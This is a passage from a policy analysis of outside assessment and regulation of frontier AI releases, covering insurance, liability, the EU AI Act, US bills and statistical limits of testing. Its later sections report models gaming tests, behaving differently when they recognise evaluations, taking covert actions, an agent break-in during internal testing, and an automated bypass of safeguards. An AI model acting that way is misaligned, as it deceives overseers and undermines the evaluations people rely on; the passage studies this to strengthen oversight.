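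Insurers also prefer losses that don't all arrive together, but many businesses use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, released forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. These forms concern ordinary businesses rather than AI developers, but they suggest that few insurers would want to cover a developer whose model all those businesses share. If the law required insurance and nobody would sell it, no developer could release anything, and governments would face pressure to lower the required amount.

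An insurer needs to see a risk before it can judge it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and, in CSIS's view, never developed a good way to verify what customers claimed. However, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 forced cyber insurers to check, partly with scores based on weaknesses visible from the internet. Even by that account, they started late, and an outside scan reveals little about an AI agent's permissions.

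Customers also hesitate to share internal data, because an insurer might use it to refuse a claim. An AI developer would have the same fear, and could tell its insurer less than it now tells METR. Insurers might hire auditors to examine developers for them. That would be useful, but readers would have to ask whether the auditor could risk displeasing the insurer that pays it. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Underwriting Company already helps fund AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute.

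Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law says who is liable for what. Koivula and Tlaie also want liability laws in place, and see insurers' main role as offering discounts to developers that undergo credible outside assessments. Offering discounts is a more realistic role for insurers than preparing the assessments.

### Few assessors and many secrets

All of these arrangements need qualified people. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field of independent evaluators as growing but still young. Thurnherr and colleagues note that few people are proficient at designing biosecurity tests. Anthropic says a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist, which is partly why its framework leaves developers to run their own tests.

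Hadfield and Clark expect guaranteed demand to solve the problem, since engineers could leave AI companies to found verification businesses. Many of the new assessors would then have friends at the companies they assessed, and perhaps shares in them. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that governments help third-party assessment develop by providing free testing software, grants, computing power and accreditation, though they consider some of this support suitable for only two to four years. Training assessors also takes time, so a law that suddenly required outsiders to prepare every assessment would probably lead to rushed work or a queue of models waiting for release.

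A small field also makes it harder to keep developers' secrets confidential. A third party writing a capability assessment needs to know how the developer's tools work. To write the whole safety case, it would also need to know how the developer trained the model, how the model's safeguards work and where they have failed. If only three organisations can do this work, rival developers will have to give this information to the same ones.

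Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, and it suggests waiting periods before they take other jobs. An assessor could still remember one company's methods while working at another. The rotation that Koivula and Tlaie propose would prevent assessors from getting too close to developers, but it would also expose each developer's secrets to more outsiders. Assessment organisations could use separate teams for rival companies, but most don't have enough staff. Until they do, sending outsiders to run particular tests on the developer's premises would be safer than teaching them everything a safety case requires.

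### When an outsider's case proves wrong

Suppose an assigned assessor had written the whole safety case for the invented release, and a customer then used the model to shut down a hospital's network. The developer would say it had relied on the experts. The assessor would say nobody had told it about an earlier checkpoint that had completed the attack. The authority that assigned the assessor would say it had followed the rules. All three might be telling the truth, so the hospital would have to work out whom to sue.

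Legal protection for certified developers would make the hospital's position harder. Hadfield and Freedman favour letting developers use verification in their defence, and cite an Ohio bill under which a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured party proved otherwise. Such protection would give developers a reason to take part, but would also make a certificate from a lenient verifier more valuable. Anthropic's framework rejects any such presumption, immunity or safe harbour for developers that comply with federal rules.

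Assessors' liability is also difficult to set. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that uncertainty about it could push third parties into exploitative contracts, and suggest that government institutes might take on the liability temporarily. Assessors have less reason to be careful if they face no liability, but full liability might lead them to refuse to work on dangerous models, and a small nonprofit could never pay for a catastrophe.

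Under a workable rule, the developer would be responsible for the decision to release and for the truth of what it told the assessor, and the assessor would be responsible for testing competently and reporting honestly. A court could apply that rule to a capability assessment by reading the test records and the messages between the two. Applying it to a safety case that a third party wrote would be much harder, because the developer's account of its safeguards would be mixed with the assessor's judgement of them on almost every page.

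## Review by regulators and consultation of the public

Licensed verifiers, assigned assessors and compulsory insurance all need a government behind them, to make developers take part and to act when an assessor finds a danger. A government can also review a release itself. It may have any of four powers:

1. *To see the assessment*, including the parts that the developer does not publish.
2. *To test the model*, or to send someone else to test it.
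3. *To demand changes*, such as stronger safeguards.
4. *To forbid release*, or to stop a model that is already in use.

In the invented release, an official with only the first power could read that the model failed all 10 attempts at a network attack. With the second, she could run 100 more attempts and might see it succeed. The third would let her order better safeguards, and the fourth would let her delay the launch until the developer had added them. Acting before launch matters because an order to withdraw a model achieves little once people have downloaded it.

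The developer prepares its own assessment under all the schemes in the table, which includes two bills that Congress has not passed.

| Scheme | See | Test | Demand changes | Forbid release | Who reviews, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can withdraw a model, but does not approve it first | The European Commission, with public money, and evaluators whom the developer appoints |
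| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Partly | No | No | No | No outside review required |
| British and American institutes | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No | No | The institute, with public money |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | An outside auditor whom the company engages |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Through a licensed verifier | Weakly | Only in an emergency | A verifier whom the developer chooses and pays |
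| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the developer makes the changes or the deadline passes | The National Security Agency, a public body |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than any other law already in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it (Articles 91 to 93). The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is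 higher.

A developer does not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can test a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It will often be testing a model that people are already using.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, or in some circumstances up to 15 business days later. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Such a report is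 close to a safety case, though the Code does not use the term.

The Code also requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The developer must explain in its report how it met the conditions.

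Both exceptions are sensible. Retesting a slightly altered model would waste the time of scarce assessors, and a developer can't hire assessors when none are available. But the developer is the first to judge whether each exception applies, and few organisations can do this work at short notice, so the second exception could apply quite often. The Code also lets the developer choose the evaluator, so a company could follow it and still pick the assessor it expected to be most lenient.

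### The American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent of third-party involvement. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Officials do not test the model, and developers can release it without involving third parties as long as they disclose this.

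New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but makes developers report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Even under the ban, the developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court would have considered the question only later.

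Illinois went further than both states. Its SB 315 differs mainly in requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and a federal draft soon adopted the idea.

Two Californian bills dealt with the reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. It was an early version of the licensed verification that Fathom and others now promote. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints from the public about their conduct. A register like that would not require anyone to commission an audit, but it would let a government record which auditors had done poor work.

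### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with developers. They have the second power only while a developer cooperates, and they do not have the third or fourth.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that extended the American arrangement but kept it voluntary. Agencies must develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

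Thirty days is far longer than the four days SecureBio had with Astra, and officials can use classified weapons knowledge that a nonprofit lacks. A developer that expected a bad result could still decline to take part, or take part and then release the model anyway.

Six companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord gives the government none of the four powers. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no penalty. The accord may still help people who want a stricter law, because a company that has promised to have an auditor will find it harder to argue that auditors are unworkable.

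### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsored it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It imposes greater duties on larger developers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
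| Large | Over the past three years, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

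The annual auditor, unlike the licensed verifier, checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Without them, the audit would be of little use if the framework were as thin as the one Anthropic wrote for California.

The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. This test addresses the problem that a company cannot lose more than it has. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion accident, a 0.5% chance means an expected $25 billion of damage against $10 billion of benefits,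 so the model would fail even though the developer would gain from releasing it. In practice, nobody knows the probability of an accident, and the benefits are almost as hard to estimate, so a verifier that wanted to please its customer could pass the model by being optimistic about either.

Developers would choose their auditors and verifiers. An auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Apollo Research already applies roughly this rule to itself. Verifiers would also have to convince the Under Secretary that they were independent of the AI industry. These requirements would not stop a developer from switching to a more lenient verifier.

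Other provisions would do more to protect an honest verifier. Its report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not quietly have the final version softened. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. But the Under Secretary would decide whether to re-check anything, whereas the re-checks in Gujarat were routine and random.

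The licensing rules also give verifiers a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short. But the verifier could keep it if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The threat of a lawsuit would add very little. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Hospitals therefore could not sue the verifier over an attack that cost them more than $1 billion but injured nobody. Because the immunity covers only catastrophes, a verifier might be easier to sue over a smaller failure.

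Verifiers would have a right to see unredacted records and to have access to systems and staff, and would have to report any limits on their access. The public would see a redacted version. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. If METR disputes a redaction by Anthropic, its only recourse is to object publicly.

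The bill is weaker on the third power. After a critical report, a developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. A developer that missed these steps could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not clearly specify what happens if the developer answers on time but the verifier finds the answer inadequate, though the Under Secretary's rules might.

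The fourth power, for emergencies, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof would fall on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer.

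An emergency order could cover training and internal use, which a review limited to releases would miss. But under this bill, the hypothetical release would go ahead without anyone's permission. No official could claim that a catastrophe was imminent when the record showed 10 failed attempts, and a six-monthly report might arrive months after the launch.

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

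### Which laws the states could keep

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the harm from preemption made it worse than no law.

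In July the sponsors narrowed the clause so that it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. General consumer law, rules for users of AI and protections for children would remain. The change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But Trahan's summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the clause.

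On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard for states rather than a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, and only weaker laws would be overridden. Unlike the July text, the outline would probably let Illinois require a state agency to randomly assign the auditors who review safety cases, even if Congress had left that choice to developers.

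*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises a difficulty with the floor, which is who decides whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require audits twice a year but let auditors hold shares in the developer, and someone would have to judge whether that was stricter than one audit a year by an auditor with no shares. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard across all 50 states and warned in a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most. That concern matters less for frontier safety rules, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford lawyers to handle the differences between states.

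At the start of December the bill's future was uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, since he had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its text was not yet public.

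Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with too few seats to override a presidential veto on their own. OpenAI supports compulsory third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

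### Review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants officials to examine models before the public can use them. He told CBS News that the government "should be the one testing it" (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*). He announced his American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

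Under the bill, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new or substantially modified model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that would help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review once by another 30 days. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, MeriTalk reports.

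In the invented release, this bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would let the NSA repeat the network attack with its own experts before any customer had the model, and would require the developer to deal with the result. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government review. He is right about clearances, at least for tests that draw on classified information about weapons.

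The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means that a model could pass because nobody had finished reviewing it. If six developers each released four models a year, the NSA would have about two reviews under way at any time with 30-day reviews, and about four with 60-day reviews. Substantial modifications would add to that workload. METR spent over seven weeks reviewing only the part of one Anthropic report that dealt with automated research, so 30 days for a whole model is tight. Congress could pass this law but give the agency too few staff to review models properly.

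Its scope is also narrower, because the reviews concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks and begin when a developer wants to release a model. The Hugging Face break-in, in which agents attacked another company during an internal test, would have happened before the NSA saw the model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use but lets a model launch without approval. The two bills would therefore complement each other fairly well, with verifiers watching the company throughout the year and a public agency checking the most dangerous abilities before a launch.

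Other members of Congress want the federal government to have the power to block models rather than approve them. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. The break-in started inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill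 would probably not have covered it.

### How much say the public has now

Consultation lets people outside the company and the government comment on a proposal before the decision. The major schemes for frontier AI barely provide for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public could comment on the Under Secretary's draft rules and report safety incidents in confidence, but could not comment on a particular model before its release, because the developer may wait until that day to publish its report.

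Proposals to consult the public about individual releases remain undeveloped. The closest experiments have dealt with other questions. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. This can show how people want a model to act, but it doesn't cover whether a developer has shown that the model is safe enough to release. Public consultation on nuclear reactors and medicines is a better guide for that question.

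Britain's nuclear regulators can assess a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The reactor company writes the safety case and pays for the regulators' time. It also publishes its documents online, without security details and trade secrets, and invites comments from anyone. The company replies to each comment, and the regulators read the comments and replies. The Environment Agency, which covers pollution and waste, separately publishes its provisional conclusions and consults on them, usually for about 12 weeks. The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, began in January 2017 and ended with acceptance in February 2022. Building the reactor still requires a separate licence for each site.

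The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes takes a difficult drug application to an advisory committee of outside doctors, scientists and statisticians, usually with someone representing consumers or patients. The company and the FDA each write a briefing, and the FDA publishes both shortly before the meeting. The committee questions both sides in public and sets aside time, normally at least an hour, for anyone who has asked to speak. Patients often use this time to describe what the disease is like or which side effects they would accept. The committee then usually votes.

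An advisory committee's vote does not bind the FDA. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main question was whether one favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June on a different legal basis, and three members of the committee resigned. The vote still made public that the FDA's own advisers had found the evidence inadequate.

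### What consultation could add for AI

An argument for release rests partly on claims about the world, and other people may know more about those than the developer does, even if the public would add little to the technical side of a hacking test. In the invented release, the developer assumed that a severe attack takes a long chain of steps. A hospital's network manager might reply that an attack on her hospital would take only three, because it still runs software last updated in 2015. More test runs on the simulated network would not have revealed that.

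The public should also have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Whether to tolerate a one-in-ten-million annual chance of 1,000 deaths is not a technical question, so the people who might die have as much right to answer it as the engineers do.

Some public comments would also be of little use to officials. A developer could ask its customers to demand a quick release, a rival could encourage objections, and anyone could use AI to write 100,000 letters. Officials would have to judge comments by the reasons they gave and give little weight to their number. An FDA-style committee handles this better than an open website because its members can question speakers.

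Much of the evidence would have to stay secret, including instructions for weapons, ways around the safeguards and the exact test questions. The FRONTIER Act would also allow redactions to protect trade secrets and national security. A developer could still publish the main claim, the threats it considered, the kinds of test it ran, the thresholds and the list of people who would have access. The network manager could make her objection from that information alone. A small panel with security clearances could examine the rest and say publicly whether the secret evidence supported the published claim.

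Time is the bigger obstacle. A five-year assessment suits a reactor that will run for 60 years, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. It would make more sense to consult at length once a year on the questions that every release raises, such as which threats to test and how much risk to accept. An individual release could then have a short comment period, perhaps two weeks within the NSA's 30, and only if the model had crossed a new threshold. A developer would object that this tells competitors what it is about to launch. The objection is fair, though companies often announce models before most people can use them.

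In the British and American precedents, public comments are not binding. They matter because the regulator can refuse the application, which gives the company a reason to answer them well. If comments on an AI release went to a developer that could launch regardless, it could acknowledge them without changing anything. A government should therefore acquire the power to demand changes or forbid release before it puts much effort into consultation, or at least introduce the two together.

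Comments on rules have more legal force than comments on releases. An American agency writing a regulation generally has to answer the significant objections, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every large developer's safety framework. A hospital association that wanted network attacks tested on old, badly maintained systems would do better to ask during those 180 days than to wait for the release of a particular model.

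## Which safety claims an outsider can verify

Even a regulator with the power to test a model and forbid its release has to work out which of the developer's claims it can check. It can check some in an afternoon if it has the right files, but others may be impossible for anyone, including the developer, to check at present.

### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence an outsider needs | What could still be wrong |
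|---|---|---|
| The model got this score | The same model, test and settings, and transcripts of the original runs | The model had seen the answers or cheated, or the developer published the best of many results |
| The testers drew out its full ability | Their tools, instructions and computing budget, and the freedom to try better ones | After release, someone finds a method that no tester thought of |
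| The tested model is the released one | Matching digital fingerprints of the two | The model is the same, but its tools or safeguards have changed |
| The safeguards work in use | Determined attacks on the live system, and records of what got through | Someone invents a new attack |
| The company followed its procedures | Records that the auditor picks, and private interviews | Records are missing, or staff properly followed a bad procedure |
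| The model has no hidden dangerous behaviour | Tests it does not recognise, training records and a look at its inner workings | The behaviour appears only in circumstances that nobody tested |

The claims are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. A score reports how the model did on a test on a particular day, while the claim in the last row covers everything the model might ever do.

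A score is easy to check because someone else can run the same test again, but an accurate score can still mislead. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours half the time. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting faults in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The same problem later left METR without a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can also choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4, MINT Research reports. If a developer publishes only its best result, an outsider can confirm that result but learns nothing about the others.

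Elicitation is harder to check because there is always something else to try. Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget for simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes what a model did with a particular budget and set of tools, and is only a lower limit on its ability. In the invented release, an outsider could check that the testers used good tools, then try some improvements of her own. If none of them helped, she could reasonably believe that the testers had tried hard enough, but a customer could still find an improvement that she had missed.

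An outsider can check that the released model is the one the testers used by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. Changing even one of a model's billions of numbers changes its fingerprint, so a match is strong evidence that the files are the same. A mismatch shows that they differ, but only more testing can establish whether the developer made a trivial fix or added a dangerous capability.

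An outsider can refute a claim that safeguards stop every attack by finding one that succeeds. The AI Security Institute's experts found one method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the method automatically, even when the model was working through many steps. Testers who only typed in requests by hand might have thought the safeguards much stronger. OpenAI wants testers' effort to match that of the attacker described in the claim, because testers with an unlimited budget could make a danger look worse than it is.

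### What 10 failures establish

Even if the outsider is satisfied with the tools and instructions in the hypothetical release, the model's failure in all 10 attempts at the network attack may have been bad luck.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any success rate that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. For 10 failures, this rules out rates above about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. The developer's result of 10 failures in 10 attempts is therefore compatible with a model that completes the attack one time in four.

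Showing that the success rate is below 0.1% takes far more attempts. The tester needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which requires about 3,000 attempts that all fail. If the model succeeds once, she needs about 4,700 attempts in total. When there are no successes, dividing three by the number of failures gives the approximate upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence.

Whether a 0.1% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone who tries 1,000 times at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost $20 in computing power, the average cost of a success would be $20,000, which a criminal gang could easily pay. For this reason, OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. A victim might notice 999 failed attacks on one network, but an attacker could instead try 1,000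 networks once each.

### Checking a company's records

An outsider can check whether a company followed its own procedures mostly by examining records and interviewing staff. Suppose a developer says that a qualified employee reviewed each of 20,000 warnings from its monitoring system, but 5% of the reviews were faulty. An auditor who picks 59 reviews at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. She would need about the same number if there were 20 million reviews. Sampling therefore takes little work, and a company that expects it has a good reason to keep proper records.

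The auditor has to be able to recognise faults, and some are hard to see. For example, a form may carry the right signature even though the signer never read the transcript. If she notices only half of the faults, she needs to check 119 records instead of 59. She also has to draw the sample herself from a complete list, or the company could leave out the worst cases.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare events. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one record in a million, the auditor would need to check about three million records. A targeted search can find incidents that a random sample would miss, but it has to cover all the records and look for the right signs. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models did not cover all the records.

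Both calculations account only for chance. If the testers gave the model poor hacking tools, 3,000 failures would give a precise estimate of how it performs with those tools, but not with better ones. If the simulated network was modern and well maintained, the failures would be weak evidence about a hospital whose software is ten years old. Similarly, the auditor could not infer how the cybersecurity department behaves from 59 spotless records in the biology department. A larger sample makes a result more precise but doesn't make the test more relevant, so a reader who sees "3,000 attempts" may overestimate the strength of the evidence.

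### Models that recognise tests

A test is useful only if the model would behave much the same way with a real customer. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would, making the result too reassuring, or may hide an ability by failing on purpose. Repeating the test won't help, because the model can recognise it every time.

When a model behaves differently in tests, researchers call this evaluation awareness, although it need not involve awareness in any deep sense. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that safety claims have to be narrowed once such a difference is known, whatever its cause.

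Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how recognising a test affects its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that recognising a test changed o3's behaviour, but neither experiment measured how often o3 acts covertly with real customers.

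It is harder to say how common the problem is. In one evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. The true rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the inner workings of another model, Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned the test in 0.8%.

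A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model showed clear signs of suspecting a test of its alignment in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, but still answered correctly. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) offers a possible explanation: the effect of recognition depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. A single rate of recognition is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, similarly concludes that safety claims should state which kind of recognition the researchers measured.

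One remedy is to use tests that models are less likely to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how recognisable a test is, which an auditor could use before relying on the test. Another remedy is to make a weaker claim that the evidence supports, such as "The model did not sabotage its developer in tests that it could probably recognise".

Developers can also train a model to behave better, but an auditor may then be unsure what has improved. OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour and made its models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the reduction may have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

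### What a look inside the model adds

Activations are the intermediate results of the calculations a model performs to produce an answer. Researchers can compare the activations from obvious tests with those from ordinary conversations and build a detector for the difference. They can then suppress the pattern linked to recognising a test and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat, which the original tests would have understated.

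Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. It says they should assume that models always recognise tests and that this materially affects every result obtained without deeper access. This is a sensible precaution, but GPT-5.5's correct answers suggest that the assumption does not always hold. Still, Apollo's experiment with o3 required editing the model's reasoning, which an evaluator who could only send questions and read answers could not have done.

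These methods also have limits. A detector can only find patterns similar to those in the examples its builders chose. Suppressing one pattern may also change something else, so that the altered model differs slightly from the one customers will use. An auditor who looks inside a model and finds no problem has better evidence that none exists, but not proof.

Earlier copies of a model can show whether a tendency grew during training, which tests of the finished model alone cannot. Apollo tested copies that OpenAI had saved while training a version of o3 without safety training. MINT Research reports that, in a scenario about breaking a promise, a late copy sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier copy.

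### Access levels under the EU Code

How much an outsider can verify depends on the access the developer gives. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not define the term exactly, though it mentions three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access level for each.

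| Level and standard | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Send questions and read the answers and reasoning; test earlier copies and versions without safety training; switch off filters | Its safeguards and how well they perform, its instructions to the model, and brief statements about its own tests | Obvious abilities and weaknesses |
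| AL2, state of the art | Also train the model on their own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also how it ran its own tests | A better estimate of the model's full ability, and of how well safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3, more innovative | Also see and change the model's inner workings | Also full test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Whether reported results hold up, and some signs of hidden abilities |

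AL1 and AL2 require that evaluators get at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. Evaluators often get less time than AL1 requires. Apollo and the AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR's test of Opus 5.5 in 2026 also fell short of 20 days. A developer could offer the tools AL2 requires but less time than AL1 requires, which would leave evaluators too little time to use those tools properly.

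Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable. OpenAI has let outsiders train its models on their own data, and some companies have shared detailed information about their safeguards with government institutes. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the inner workings of a closed model, which AL3 would require. METR's access at Anthropic later that year is hard to place on this scale because it concerns the company's records and staff as much as its models.

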